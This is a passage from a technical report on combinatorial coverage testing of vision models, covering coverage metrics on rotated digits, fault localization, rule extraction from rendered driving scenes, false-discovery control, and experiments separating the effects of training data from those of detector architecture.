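To find each image's region, the team compressed the image into a short list of numbers with an autoencoder, a simpler version of the network in CIT4DNN. They then reduced each list to two numbers, which give the image's position in a square, and divided the square into 25 equal regions.

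Every image contains six pairs of values. Cody and colleagues called a rotated image covered if all six pairs occurred among the upright images, and uncovered otherwise. The table gives the results for five of the angles.

| Angle | Accuracy, covered images | Accuracy, uncovered images | Uncovered images out of 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15° | 96% | 81% | 161 |
| 30° | 76% | 51% | 375 |
| 45° | 49% | 18% | 1,683 |
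| 60° | 31% | 10% | 2,126 |
| 90° | 21% | 9% | 3,152 |

Accuracy was much lower on uncovered images at every angle, and from 60° onward it was no better than guessing, so a missing pair helped to identify difficult images. But the network, which had classified 99% of upright digits correctly, classified only 49% correctly at 45° even when no pair was missing. By these figures, about three quarters of its errors at 45° were on covered images.

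A missing pair may also be more a symptom of the difficulty than its cause. If a rotated 7 lands in a region that contains upright 4s but no upright 7s, the autoencoder has encoded it like a 4, and the classifier is likely to mistake it for a 4 too. The separation between hard and easy images came mostly from pairing region with the other properties, as region alone did not separate them nearly as well. When the team counted every image as uncovered if its region contained an uncovered image, the accuracies at 45° were 55% and 39%, and at 90° the "uncovered" images did slightly better than the others.

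As the angle grew from 15° to 90°, the share of upright pairs missing from the rotated images rose from 4% to 28% as accuracy fell. The share of rotated pairs missing from the upright images stayed between 5% and 10% with no clear trend, which is surprising because this is the direction that accounts for the aircraft result. One reason may be that the measure counts pairs but ignores how many images contain them. At 30°, 5% of the pairs were missing from training, and they appeared in 375 images. At 90°, 9% were missing, and they appeared in 3,152 images.

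Cody and colleagues also compared two networks on digits rotated by 30°, 45° and 60°. The first was trained only on digits at 15°, and the second on digits at 0°, 15° and 30°. The more varied training set reduced the number of uncovered test images from 1,337 to 232 out of 30,000. Accuracy on covered images rose from 75% to 85%, so most of the improvement was on images that both training sets covered. The second network also trained on 12,000 images instead of 9,000, and its training angles included one of the test angles, 30°.

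Using missing pairs to choose new training images had mixed results. When the team continued training the upright-digit network on uncovered images alone, its accuracy on rotated digits did not improve, and adding 50 or 100 such images to a random sample made the result worse. Drawing images from the regions where uncovered images occurred worked better than random selection. *Combinatorial Testing Applications for Artificial Intelligence Metacognition*, by Lanus and Freeman, cites another study in which a few images selected by set difference improved a model more than the same number chosen at random.

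### Which properties to count

Cody and colleagues found no correlation between coverage and error in initial experiments that left out the region. Turning a 7 on its side does not change which digit it is or whether it has a loop, and it hardly changes the average pixel value. Nearly every pair of values for these three properties therefore occurs among the upright images. Without the region, a tester would have found almost no missing combinations for digits turned by 90°, although the network was right on 17% of them.

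If a car manufacturer moves the camera from the windscreen to the bumper, every pedestrian appears from a lower angle, but an input model that lists only lighting, clothing and distance doesn't capture the change. High coverage is reassuring only if the model lists the properties that affect the detector.

A learned property can register changes that nobody thought to list, but its values have no names, like the numbers in CIT4DNN.

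Lanus and Freeman describe an experiment that identifies which named properties are important. They first assemble a test set that contains every combination. They then withhold one combination from training, train a model from scratch, and compare its results on test images that contain the withheld combination with its results on those that don't. They repeat this for each combination, keeping the training set size and all other settings constant. If withholding combinations of a property makes no measurable difference, the coverage count can probably omit that property.

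The team applied this to RarePlanes, a set of satellite images with labelled aircraft. Biome (the type of natural environment), hour of day and image resolution affected both precision and recall. Season affected only recall, and the maximum tilt of the satellite's view affected neither. The evidence is strongest for biome (*p* = 0.0002 for precision and 0.0007 for recall) and much weaker for season (*p* = 0.038 for recall). If ten independent tests are run on properties that have no effect, there is a 40% chance that at least one *p*-value falls below 0.05. The team reports results for each property separately, so the analysis does not show which pairs of properties matter most.

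### Coverage of neurons and the dispute over error

Some testers avoid having to choose properties by measuring coverage inside the network. DeepCT, which Ma, Juefei-Xu and colleagues presented in 2019, treats the neurons in a layer as the properties and ranges of their activation as the values. A layer of 100 neurons with two ranges each has 19,800 pairs of values from different neurons. A test set has high coverage if its images produce most of these pairs.

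Measuring combinations of neuron activations requires no labels for lighting or clothing, but it requires access to the network. Cody and colleagues point out that customers, including governments, often buy a model without the right to inspect it. A film crew also can't tell what to film from a missing pair such as "neuron 12 high, neuron 40 low", and possibly no real photograph could produce that pair. After retraining, neuron 12 may respond to something else.

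Coverage of scene properties avoids these problems, and a developer can calculate it before training begins. But it has the opposite weakness, because it does not take the network into account. Two detectors trained on the same images have the same coverage, even if one misses pedestrians that the other finds.

Also in 2019, *Structural Coverage Criteria for Neural Networks Could Be Misleading*, by Li, Ma, Xu and Cao, made two objections to coverage of neurons. First, dividing activations into ranges creates a huge space of combinations in which natural images are sparse and adversarial ones abundant, so a tester who tries to fill that space will mostly produce inputs that no camera would record. Second, in initial experiments with natural inputs, the number of misclassified inputs in a test set did not correlate with the set's coverage.

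Cody and colleagues replied that set difference coverage avoids the first objection because it compares the combinations that occur in two sets of natural images, without using the space of all possible combinations. They answered the second objection with the rotated digits, where the difference between the data sets rose as accuracy fell. They said this result clearly falsifies the earlier finding.

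Their answer to the first objection is convincing, but their answer to the second overstates the case. Li and his co-authors measured how many neuron combinations a test set activates, while Cody and colleagues measured how much two data sets differ in the properties of their images, so both results can be true. The digit correlation is also based on seven rotation angles, and rotation could have caused both the loss of accuracy and the difference in coverage. The correlation held in only one direction and depended on the learned region.

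In *Metric Learning Improves the Ability of Combinatorial Coverage Metrics to Anticipate Classification Error*, Cody and Freeman (2023) tested the idea more broadly, after earlier work had found that its usefulness depended heavily on the data set. They used three simple classifiers and six small data tables, on subjects such as wine, rice and breast cancer. They divided the test items into those the classifier got right and those it got wrong, and calculated the share of training combinations missing from each group. They took a larger difference between the groups as a sign that coverage anticipates error better.

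They then repeated the calculation after metric learning, which transforms the features so that items of the same class lie closer together and items of different classes further apart. There were 18 cases, one for each data set and each *t* from 2 to 4. The best of three metric-learning methods increased the difference in ten cases, made no significant change in five and reduced it in three, all in the rice data.

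The size of the groups could account for much of the basic difference. A typical wine test set had about 36 wines, and the most accurate classifier got about five wrong. Each wine has 78 pairs of values, so five wines contain at most 390 of the 1,950 possible pairs, and most training pairs must be missing from them. The 31 correctly classified wines contain many more pairs. If group size explains the difference, the difference should grow with accuracy, because the group of errors shrinks, and Cody and Freeman found that it did. The difference should also disappear when the groups are about equal. It was close to zero in only one case, for a classifier that was right 48% of the time.

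The comparison between original and transformed features is fairer, because the groups are the same in both. But the metric-learning methods used all the available data, including the class labels of the test items, which a developer would not have when predicting errors on new images.

### How often a combination occurs

The invented pedestrian images from the start of this report contain all four pairs of lighting and clothing, so their pairwise coverage is 100%, even though only 2% of them show dark clothing at night. A set with equal numbers of all four pairs would have the same coverage.

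Lanus, Lee and colleagues (2025) argue that presence alone is a poor measure of training data, because a network adjusts its weights through repeated examples and may learn nothing useful from one. They therefore measure how often each combination occurs. CODEX reports this frequency as a proportion:

frequency of a combination = images that contain it / all images

Whether a pair's frequency is low depends on the number of possible pairs. Lighting and clothing have four pairs of values, so an even distribution would give each 25%, and 2% is very low. Street condition and time of day in the street-crossing model have 20 pairs, so an even share is 5%. The absolute number of images also matters.

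One simple remedy is to count a combination as covered only if it occurs a minimum number of times. With a minimum of 500 images, the pedestrian data would cover three of their four pairs. *Assessing and Remedying Coverage for a Given Dataset* (2018) describes methods for finding combinations with too few examples and for choosing new data to fill the gaps. One new item can help fill several gaps, so there can be far fewer additions than gaps.

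A comparison of two data sets can also use how often each combination occurs, instead of whether it occurs. Kuhn, Raunak and Kacker flag a combination if it occurs more than *T* times as often in one set as in the other, where the user chooses *T*. Suppose a vehicle works only at night, and half the pedestrians it meets wear dark clothes. In 10,000 images from this vehicle, 5,000 show dark clothing at night, compared with 200 in a training set of the same size. Set difference coverage is 0, because both night pairs occur in the training set. But "night, dark" is 25 times as common as in training, which exceeds a threshold of 10. "Night, bright" is only about six times as common, which is below it. If the data sets differ in size, the comparison should use proportions instead of counts.

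*Explainable Validation and Feature Reduction in Machine Learning* (Badorf, Durso, Raunak, Kuhn and others), a paper from a 2026 workshop on combinatorial testing, applies this kind of frequency comparison to training and validation data.

It is still unclear how much an uneven distribution of combinations harms a model. In their 2025 pilot study, Lanus, Lee and colleagues varied how unevenly combinations occurred in one open data set and trained several classical machine-learning algorithms on it. Performance sometimes fell and sometimes rose as the distribution became more uneven. Standard measures of a feature's importance did not predict the effect, and adding data did not always reduce it.

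Extra training examples of common combinations can raise average accuracy even while the rare combinations get worse, if the same combinations are common in the test set. More data from the same source may also fail to help, because the proportions of combinations stay the same.

CODEX can plot a model's performance on each combination against the combination's frequency in the data. If a detector's miss rate rose steeply below a certain frequency, the developer could collect enough images to bring each combination above that frequency. Rare combinations can be difficult for other reasons, though. A pedestrian in dark clothing at night has little contrast with the background, and would probably be harder to detect than one in daylight even if both appeared equally often in training. Models can also fail on frequent combinations, as shown by the classifiers that failed throughout a densely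 sampled range of camera and light settings.

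## Finding the combination behind a set of failures

A failed test scene contains many combinations, and usually several could explain the failure. The seven street scenes from the IPOG example cover every valid pair of values for lighting, clothing, distance and sun glare. Suppose a detector finds the pedestrian in six of the scenes and misses the one in "night, dark, near, no glare".

That scene contains six pairs of values. Two of them, "night, no glare" and "near, no glare", also occur in scenes where the detector succeeded, so neither is enough to cause a miss. The other four occur only in this scene: "night, dark", "night, near", "dark, near" and "dark, no glare". Any of them could be the cause, as could any of the four triples or all four values together.

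A tester can narrow the list by changing one value of the failed scene at a time. The glare value has to stay the same, because the input model does not allow glare at night.

| Extra scene | Value changed | Result (invented) | Pairs newly cleared |
|---|---|---|---|
| day, dark, near, no glare | lighting | found | "dark, near" and "dark, no glare" |
| night, bright, near, no glare | clothing | found | "night, near" |
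| night, dark, far, no glare | distance | missed | none |

After the first two extra scenes, "night, dark" is the only pair left. The detector misses the pedestrian in the third scene, so the failure does not require the pedestrian to be near. If the detector had found the pedestrian there too, "night, dark" would also be ruled out, leaving the triple "night, dark, near" as the explanation.

### Ranking the candidates

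Ghandehari, Lei and colleagues, in *A Combinatorial Testing-Based Approach to Fault Localization*, call a combination suspicious if it occurs only in failed tests, and failure-inducing if every possible test that contains it fails. Their tool, BEN, ranks suspicious combinations, then generates tests to check the highest-ranked ones.

BEN scores each value by averaging three ratios: the share of failed tests that contain the value, the failure rate among tests that contain it, and the share of suspicious combinations that include it. A combination's score is the average of its values' scores. BEN also ranks a combination higher if the other values in the failed test have low scores. In the street example, "night, dark" and "dark, near" tie for first place, so the ranking alone cannot determine which one causes the failures.

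For each leading candidate, BEN builds new tests that contain the combination and fills the other cells with the least suspicious values it can. For "night, dark", it would choose a middle or far distance. BEN drops the candidate if any of these tests passes and reports the combination as failure-inducing if they all fail. When no suspicious pair is left, it moves on to triples.

Ghandehari and colleagues assume that a given test always has the same result. This normally holds for a detector and a single image, but not for a test scene, which stands for many possible images. In the earlier invented data, the miss rate for dark clothing at night was 38%, so testing a single image would wrongly rule out that pair 62% of the time. *Faster Location in Combinatorial Interaction Testing* (2023) notes that nondeterministic environments may not support methods that choose each test from earlier results,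 and allows for redundant tests instead. With a detector, it is safer to estimate and compare the scenes' miss rates than to rule out a combination after one success.

The number of candidates grows quickly with the number of properties. In *BayesFLo*, Ji, Mak and colleagues (2024) extended the street-crossing model of Gladisch and colleagues to 15 properties, including the car's speed. They assumed, without running a detector, that every scene with both a reflecting road and a fast car fails, and marked the 23 scenes of a pairwise array accordingly. Six scenes counted as failures, which left 54 suspicious pairs. BEN ranked the true pair fifth.

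BayesFLo instead calculates the probability that each combination is a cause. Every value starts with a small probability, here 1/38, and a combination starts with the product of its values' probabilities. A pair therefore starts at 1/1,444 and a triple at 1/54,872, which reflects the experience that software faults usually involve few factors. A passed test reduces the probability of every combination in it to zero. For a suspicious combination *c*, the new probability is:

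probability of *c* = starting probability of *c* / probability that the suspicious combinations explain every failed test containing *c*

In Ji and colleagues' table of results, only two of the 54 pairs occur in all six failed scenes. One is the true pair, and the other is rain with a particular type of sky. BayesFLo gave each a probability of 0.50. When Ji and colleagues doubled the starting probabilities for the five properties they had added, which include speed, the true pair's probability rose to 0.67. This matches the two-to-one odds they had put in, because both pairs fit the test results equally well. One more scene, with rain, that type of sky and a slow car, would distinguish the two pairs.

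BayesFLo has a clearer advantage when the cause is a triple. In an experiment on aircraft collision-avoidance software with a known three-way fault, two of 19 tests failed, leaving eight suspicious pairs and 141 suspicious triples. BayesFLo ranked the true triple first, even with equal starting probabilities, because it could explain both failures and no single pair could. BEN would have checked all eight pairs before any triple.

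### Rules extracted from rendered scenes

These methods need properties with a few discrete values. Distance, angle and colour vary continuously, so a tester has to divide them into ranges and may put the boundary between "near" and "far" in the wrong place. In *A Programmatic and Semantic Approach to Explaining and Debugging Neural Network Based Object Detectors*, Kim, Pasareanu and colleagues (2019) use an algorithm to find the boundaries.

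They described their scenes in Scenic, a programming language in which a short program defines a family of scenes. In their first scenario, a car has strayed onto a traffic island. The program fixes the camera's position, picks a time between 6:00 and 18:00, places the car at a random visible spot on the island and turns it by up to 90° either way. It also requires the car to be 5 to 20 metres away and in the right half of the view. Properties the program doesn't set, such as weather, colour and car model, vary at random.

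Kim and colleagues rendered the scenes in the video game Grand Theft Auto V and ran SqueezeDet, a small convolutional detector they had trained on 10,000 other images from the game, on the results. They labelled an image "incorrect" if its F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 0.8 or lower. In an image with one car, a single false detection lowers the F1 score to 0.67, so an image can be "incorrect" even if the detector found the car.

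They used 950 images per scenario to look for rules, with two methods:

- A decision tree repeatedly splits the images at the value that best separates correct from incorrect ones, such as a distance of 8.84 metres. Each path through the tree is a rule.
- The anchors method starts from one image and looks for a short list of conditions under which similar scenes nearly always have the same result. Rendering all those scenes would take too long, so Kim and colleagues trained a random forest, a collection of decision trees, to predict the result from the scene properties.

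They also tried a version of each method that used information about which neurons were active. They then added each rule to the Scenic program as a requirement and rendered 500 new images. The table shows the percentage that SqueezeDet got wrong.

| Scenario | No rule | Tree | Tree with neurons | Anchors | Anchors with neurons |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car on a traffic island | 34.7 | 70.3 | 73.0 | 87.2 | 67.4 |
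| One car partly hiding another | 27.7 | 41.8 | 44.9 | 35.7 | 42.2 |
| Three cars merging, low sun | 38.3 | 50.6 | 49.4 | 83.4 | 36.5 |
| Four cars, one cutting in | 10.4 | 37.5 | 9.9 | 57.3 | 17.6 |

Most of the 16 rules led to harder scenes, but two did not raise the failure rate at all. In the second scenario, the game added pedestrians near the camera that the program had not specified, and SqueezeDet often mistook them for cars. Kim and colleagues suspect that this is why anchors did worse there. No rule could include the pedestrians, because the game did not report them as a scene property.

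A rule with a high failure rate can also cover too few scenes to matter. The anchors rule for the fourth scenario requires particular models for three of the cars and particular ranges for three colour values. If models and colours vary evenly and independently, about one scene in 180,000 meets all six conditions. The detector does badly on these scenes, but they account for almost none of its errors in that scenario.

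### What the traffic-island rule describes

The rule that raised the failure rate from 34.7% to 87.2% has three conditions:

- The car's x coordinate on the game's map is at most −200.76.
- The car is at most 8.84 metres from the camera.
- The car model is "Pranger", one of 14 in the game.

The first two conditions are nearly the same. The camera stands at an x coordinate of −209.09, 8.33 metres from the limit in the first condition, so any car within 8.33 metres of the camera meets that condition. The first condition can exclude only cars between 8.33 and 8.84 metres away. Because the camera is fixed, position and distance vary together, and the rule is in effect the pair "near, Pranger".

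Whether this pair is an interaction remains open. Distance clearly matters on its own, since SqueezeDet got only 10.6% of images wrong for cars of any model more than about 11 metres away. But the failure rates for near cars of other models and for distant Prangers are missing. If these were, say, 70% and 27%, and the rate for distant cars of other models were 10%, adding the effects would predict 87% for near Prangers, and there would be no interaction. If the rate for near cars of other models were only 40%, the prediction would be 57%, and the interaction would be 30 points.

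A tester could find out by writing three more Scenic programs, one for each missing cell of the two-by-two table. *Scenic* (2018), the paper that introduced the language, describes a similar way to investigate a single misclassified image. The team wrote programs that each kept some properties of the scene fixed and varied others, to see which properties the error depended on.

### Predicting larger combinations from smaller ones

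Running every combination takes many tests. *TESTIFAI* (Arif, Botoeva and Hartung, 2026) describes a tool, TestifAI, that is designed to avoid most of them. The tool alters existing images instead of composing scenes. It can blur an image, brighten it or zoom in, each at six levels of severity from 0 (no change) to 5, so these three changes give 6³ = 216 combinations. One leaves the image unaltered, 15 apply one change, 75 apply two and 125 apply all three. TestifAI runs the 91 combinations with at most two changes and predicts the results of the other 125.

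The simplest prediction assumes that the changes act independently. If a model is right on 90% of images after one change and on 80% after another, it should be right on 0.9 × 0.8 = 72% after both. With a third change that leaves 70% correct, the prediction is 50.4%. Arif and colleagues propose a chi-squared test to check whether the results for pairs fit this assumption:

χ² = Σ (observed rate − predicted rate)² / [predicted rate × (1 − predicted rate) / number of images]

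Suppose the predicted rate is 72% and there are 1,000 images. An observed rate of 71% adds 0.5 to the sum, a difference chance could easily produce, while an observed rate of 60% adds 71. A large sum means that the changes do not act independently.

The multiplication rule needs a correction for models that make many errors on unaltered images. One model in the study is right on 82.2% of unaltered images. If two changes had no effect, its accuracy with both would still be 82.2%, but the rule would predict 0.822 × 0.822 = 67.6%, and the test would show a dependence that does not exist. Dividing the product by the accuracy on unaltered images, as in the earlier calculation for dark clothing at night, avoids this.

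For changes that depend on each other, TestifAI trains a random forest on the results for single changes and pairs. It also stops each test once the estimated accuracy has settled. Together these steps reduced the number of times the model had to process an image by 60% to 80%. The error in average accuracy over groups of combinations was less than 7% overall. Training on single changes and pairs gave better predictions than training on the same number of randomly chosen combinations.

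Arif and colleagues tested TestifAI on five models. Four were classifiers, for digits, small photographs, traffic signs and pairs of questions. The fifth was a detector, YOLOv11s, which they ran on 1,000 street photographs, though they describe all five tasks as classification. The changes they made affected the whole image, so the results do not show that the method can predict the effect of a pedestrian's clothing or distance.

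An average can also be accurate when the prediction for one combination is badly wrong. TestifAI can report the average accuracy for a region, such as the 27 combinations in which each change has a severity of at least 3. If it predicts 80% for one of them when the true figure is 20%, and the other 26 predictions are exact, the regional average is wrong by only 2.2 points and the average over all 216 combinations by 0.3 points. In this most severe region, where TestifAI had to predict every result, the largest error in the average was 10.9 points.

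Predictions are most likely to be wrong for cells with a true three-way interaction, such as when a model copes with any two of three changes but fails when all three are present. No prediction method can recover such a failure from the 91 results, because none of them contains a sign of it. Arif and colleagues acknowledge the problem and suggest running some three-way tests where users suspect such effects. A tester concerned about rare, severe failures should also test the cells where a wrong prediction would be most dangerous.

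### Searching real photographs

Real photographs come without a list of scene properties, and a tester cannot change one property and retake the picture. *GH-ESD* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses language models to propose descriptions of objects that a detector might get wrong, then checks these descriptions against the detector's actual errors.

First, a language model proposes conditions from general knowledge, such as "bicycle at night". A vision-language model, which takes in both images and text, also writes captions for objects in the data set, and these captions supply more conditions. Second, a vision-language model scores each object from 0 to 1 for how well it fits each condition. Third, the method checks whether errors become more common as the score rises. It kept "dumpsters that visually resemble trucks". It rejected "very distant cars" because the errors showed no consistent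 trend. There were too few examples of cars hidden by trees to decide.

To evaluate this, Zhang and colleagues collected the errors of four detectors on about 12,000 photographs. Three researchers defined 21 groups of detection errors, such as bicycles partly hidden by a person. Annotators spent 1,500 hours assigning objects to groups for this task and a related segmentation task. For each group the researchers had defined, the team took the ten objects that best fitted the matching discovered group and counted how many belonged to the researchers' group.

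| Average share of the ten that belonged | GH-ESD | HiBug2 |
|---|---|---|
| All detection errors | 73% | 63% |
| Misses | 79% | 72% |
| False detections | 64% | 51% |

HiBug2, the best earlier method, labels each object with tags such as "occluded" and searches for combinations of tags with many errors. It reported 3,666 groups, 2,770 of them with three tags, while GH-ESD reported 102. A language model classified 74% of GH-ESD's groups as matching a true group, compared with 36% of HiBug2's. Tags also don't record how objects relate to each other, so "bicycle, person, occluded" fits both a bicycle behind a person and a person behind a bicycle.

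The benchmark is easier than a real search in one respect. Zhang and colleagues replaced every wrong prediction outside the defined groups with the correct answer, so a method had few unrelated errors to mistake for a pattern. This matters because chance can easily mislead GH-ESD's trend check, which fits a line to the errors within a moving window of as few as five objects and keeps the steepest slope. If five objects have evenly spaced scores from 0.5 to 0.9 and two of them, chosen at random, are errors, the slope exceeds the required 0.2 in 40% of cases. The method also tries many windows, which makes it more likely that at least one will pass by chance.

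Zhang and colleagues also tried a stricter check based on rank correlation, corrected for the number of conditions tested. On their benchmark it did about as well as the slope, with an F1 score of 0.78 against 0.77. On ordinary data, which has many scattered errors, the stricter check would be safer.

Like the search that found the women in hats, both checks look only for groups with many errors. To learn whether people blocking the view of a bicycle cause more errors than other objects do, a tester would still have to compare bicycles behind people with bicycles hidden to the same extent by other objects.

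### False discoveries

The more combinations a tester checks, the more of them will look bad by chance. If a detector were equally good on all 321 pairs and 2,217 triples in the ten-property street-crossing model, a test at the usual 5% significance level would still flag about 16 pairs and 111 triples.

*A Tutorial on Statistically Sound Pattern Discovery* (2017) distinguishes two ways to limit false discoveries. One controls the familywise error rate, the probability of at least one false discovery. The other controls the false discovery rate, the expected share of flagged combinations that are false discoveries.

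The Bonferroni correction controls the familywise error rate by dividing the significance level by the number of tests. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure controls the false discovery rate. It sorts the *m* *p*-values from smallest to largest, compares the *k*-th with *k* × 0.05 / *m*, and flags everything up to the last one that is at or below its limit. If a tester checks ten combinations at a significance level of 0.05, and the four smallest *p*-values are 0.001, 0.004, 0.012 and 0.030, Bonferroni flags the first two because its limit is 0.005. Benjamini–Hochberg also flags the third, whose limit is 0.015.

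| *p*-value | Bonferroni limit | Benjamini–Hochberg limit |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.005 | 0.005 |
| 0.004 | 0.005 | 0.010 |
| 0.012 | 0.005 | 0.015 |
| 0.030 | 0.005 | 0.020 |

Without a correction, the tester would flag all four. Bonferroni flags two and Benjamini–Hochberg three. *Controlling the False Discovery Rate in Astrophysical Data Analysis* points out that the limit on the share of false discoveries holds on average over many analyses, so any one list can exceed it.

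Both methods work best when the tester knows the number of tests in advance, but a search often continues until it has found enough groups. *Automated Data Slicing for Model Validation* (2018) describes a tool, Slice Finder, that uses alpha-investing for this reason. The search starts with a set amount of allowed error. Each test uses some of it, and each discovery adds some back. Slice Finder tests large groups with large effects first because they are most likely to produce discoveries.

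If a detector is bad at "night, dark", it will also do worse than average on "night, dark, near", "night, dark, rain" and every other triple that contains the pair. These redundant discoveries are real differences, so no correction removes them, but they have one cause. A tester should start with the smallest combination and keep a larger one only if the added value raises the miss rate further.

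### Confirmation on fresh images

Corrections make it harder to find real weaknesses when there are few images per combination. Suppose a detector misses 4% of pedestrians in general and 30% of those in one bad pair, and the tester has nine images for each of the 321 pairs. With the Bonferroni correction, a pair needs at least five misses out of nine to be flagged, and the bad pair has only a 10% chance of that.

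Testing in two stages works much better. In the first stage, the tester flags every pair with at least two misses. This catches the bad pair 80% of the time, but it also flags about 15 ordinary pairs. In the second stage, the tester makes 60 new images for each flagged pair and keeps only the pairs with at least nine misses. If the bad pair was flagged, it passes this stage more than 99% of the time. The chance that any of the 15 ordinary pairs passes is about 1%. The second stage takes only roughly 1,000 images because it covers only the flagged pairs.

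The new images are also needed to estimate the miss rate. A pair that stands out among hundreds usually does so partly by chance, so its miss rate in the first set of images tends to be too high. The final estimate should therefore exclude the first nine images.

Kim and colleagues tested each rule on 500 new images to check that it had not arisen by chance. Their first search used 950 images and 14 car models, so only about 68 images would have shown a Pranger, and fewer still a near one. The rule for near Prangers could therefore have been a coincidence, but a failure rate of 87.2% in the 500 new images rules that out. The new images still showed the same traffic island from the same camera position, so the weakness could depend on that background. A tester would have to move the camera to other places on the map to find out whether it occurs elsewhere.

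A tester working with photographs has to set some aside before the search begins, to confirm any combination it finds. If the images come from a moving car, it is best to set aside whole journeys, because successive frames are not independent and one frame could appear to confirm a chance failure in the frame before it.

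## Separating the effect of data from that of architecture, and retraining

Once a tester has confirmed that a detector misses pedestrians in dark clothing at night, the right repair depends on the cause. More night photographs should help if the cause is gaps in the training data, and a different detector may help if the cause is the architecture. If another published detector does better on the same scenes, its architecture may not be the reason, because published detectors usually differ in their training too.

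*Training with synthetic data for drone detection in thermal imagery* (2026) compares three detectors trained with very different settings. YOLOv13 was trained with many kinds of augmentation (random changes to the training images), including mosaics and pasted objects, while Faster R-CNN had only random resizing and flipping. The team kept the versions of YOLOv13 and RF-DETR that scored best on validation images, but kept the last version of Faster R-CNN. Any of these choices could affect which objects a detector misses.

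In *Simple Training Strategies and Model Scaling for Object Detection*, Du, Zoph and colleagues (2021) raised the average precision of a RetinaNet detector on COCO from 37.0 to 44.7 by changing first its training and then its network. Longer training with stronger augmentation and regularisation, which discourages memorising the training data, added 4.5 points. Three changes to the network then added 3.2. Because the network changes came last, they might have added more or less under the original training.

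Input size affects accuracy most on small objects. When Du and colleagues enlarged the input of a Cascade R-CNN detector from 512 to 768 pixels a side, average precision rose by 5.3 points on small objects and 0.6 on large ones. A tester comparing two detectors with different input sizes could easily mistake the effect of input size for an architectural weakness on distant pedestrians.

Zhang, Chi and colleagues (2019), in *Bridging the Gap Between Anchor-based and Anchor-free Detection*, removed such differences one at a time. FCOS, which predicts an object's box from a point, scored 37.8 on COCO. A RetinaNet with one anchor per position, which predicts the box from that anchor, scored 32.5. Most of the gap came from general improvements used in FCOS, such as a different loss for box positions. Adding them to RetinaNet raised its score to 37.0. The two detectors still differed in whether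 they started from points or anchors and in how they chose positive training examples, so the team tested both selection rules with both starting points and anchors.

| Rule for choosing positive examples | Prediction from an anchor box | Prediction from a point |
|---|---|---|
| IoU with the true box | 37.0 | 36.9 |
| Position and size | 37.8 | 37.8 |

The choice between box and point made almost no difference. The remaining gap came from the selection rule, which operates only during training.

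### The crossed experiment

To separate the effect of data from that of architecture, an experimenter has to train every architecture on every training set. If the combination being tested is dark clothing at night, one set would include night scenes and dark clothing but never both in the same image. A second set would replace some of those images with images of dark clothing at night, keeping the total the same. A control set would replace the same number with new images of other combinations. If the control helps just as much, the gain came from new images in general.

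Using identical training settings can be unfair, because a learning rate that suits a convolutional network may suit a transformer badly. The experimenter can instead give each pairing of network and training set the same amount of tuning, using images outside the final test. The experimenter also needs to adjust the confidence thresholds until all the detectors make the same number of false detections per image. Otherwise, a detector could miss fewer pedestrians only because its threshold is lower.

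The table shows invented results for two networks.

| Miss rate on the combination (invented data) | Trained without it | Trained with it | Data effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network A | 40% | 12% | 28 points |
| Network B | 25% | 10% | 15 points |

A developer replaces network A, trained without the combination, with network B, trained with it, and the miss rate falls by 30 points. If the developer changes the data first, retraining A with the combination lowers the miss rate by 28 points, and switching to B's architecture lowers it by another 2. If the developer changes the architecture first, each change lowers it by 15. Both calculations are correct, so there is no single way to divide the improvement between data and architecture. Averaging them attributes 21.5 points to the data and 8.5 to the architecture, but the effect of the data is 28 points for network A and 15 for network B.

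B has a lower miss rate than A when both are trained on the same data, whether or not that data includes the combination. But suppose the published version of A was trained with the combination and the published version of B without it. Their miss rates are then 12% and 25%, which makes A's architecture look better.

Changing only the random seed also gives a somewhat different detector, because the seed determines the network's initial weights and the order of the training images. *Can Training Logs Make Model Comparisons More Precise?* (2026) describes an experiment in which each of three image classifiers was trained 50 times on each of three data sets. The standard deviation of accuracy between runs ranged from 0.13 to 0.69 percentage points, and both extremes came from the same architecture on different data sets.

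The miss rate on one combination usually varies more, because it depends on fewer images. Suppose its standard deviation between runs is 3 points and each cell of the invented table is an average of five runs. The standard error of a comparison is then:

standard error = 3 × √(number of cells compared / 5)

The 2-point difference between the networks trained with the combination has a standard error of 1.9 points, so it could easily be chance. The two data effects differ by 13 points. That comparison uses all four cells and has a standard error of 2.7 points, so chance is a very unlikely explanation.

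### Two detectors and sixteen training sets

Li, Mandakolathur and colleagues (2026) ran a crossed experiment in *Synthetic-to-Real Imagery Substitution and Augmentation for Multispectral Landmine Detection*, training both YOLOv11 and RF-DETR on each of 16 sets of aerial landmine images. The sets contained real images, computer-rendered images, and versions of both restyled by a generative network. The test used 1,320 real images covering 264 combinations of season, time of day, altitude and the proportion of infrared in the image.

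| Training set | YOLOv11, mAP at IoU 0.5 | RF-DETR, mAP at IoU 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 10,756 real images | 71.4 | 73.1 |
| Real and all synthetic images, about 43,000 | 76.3 | 69.8 |

The additional images raised YOLOv11's score by 4.9 points and lowered RF-DETR's by 3.3, so which detector was better depended on the training set. However, the landmine team trained only one model for each pairing of detector and training set, and one result suggests that single runs can be far off. With one type of synthetic image, RF-DETR scored 56.1 and 55.8 when these images made up 30% and 50% of the training set, but 70.7 when they made up 70%. The team considers the last score a probable training artefact. If one run can be off by almost 15 points, the 8-point difference between the images' effects on the two detectors is not reliable. The detectors also had different learning rates and augmentation,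 so "architecture" here includes the training method.

The effect of the additional images varied with the conditions. Averaged over both detectors, mAP fell from 85.7 to 84.8 at an altitude of 5 metres and rose from 59.7 to 61.6 at 20 metres. YOLOv11 gained 11.8 points on purely infrared images but only about 3 to 4 on mostly visible-light ones. The test set had five images per full combination, too few to show which combinations improved.

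### Retraining on overlapping cars

In *Scenic*, Fremont and colleagues tested whether training a detector on images that show a known weakness can fix it. They trained SqueezeDet, the small detector from the traffic-island experiment, on 5,000 images that other researchers had collected in Grand Theft Auto V while the game drove a car automatically. They then replaced 250 of these with images from a Scenic program that places one car partly behind another, and repeated the training eight times with different random selections.

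Average precision rose from 61.7 to 65.8 on new images of overlapping cars and stayed at about 36 on ordinary images. But the miss rate on overlapping cars fell only from 34.3% to 32.7%, which is within the variation between runs. Precision improved more clearly, from 62.8% to 68.9%, so the improvement came mainly from fewer false or badly placed boxes.

A second experiment did reduce misses. The training set had 1,000 images from Scenic programs, and the team varied how many of them came from the overlap program. The rest showed two cars at random positions, so the cars seldom overlapped much.

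| Share of overlap images in training | Miss rate, overlapping cars | Miss rate, ordinary two-car scenes |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 17.9% | 4.3% |
| 10% | 13.1% | 3.8% |
| 20% | 10.3% | 4.0% |
| 30% | 9.9% | 3.5% |

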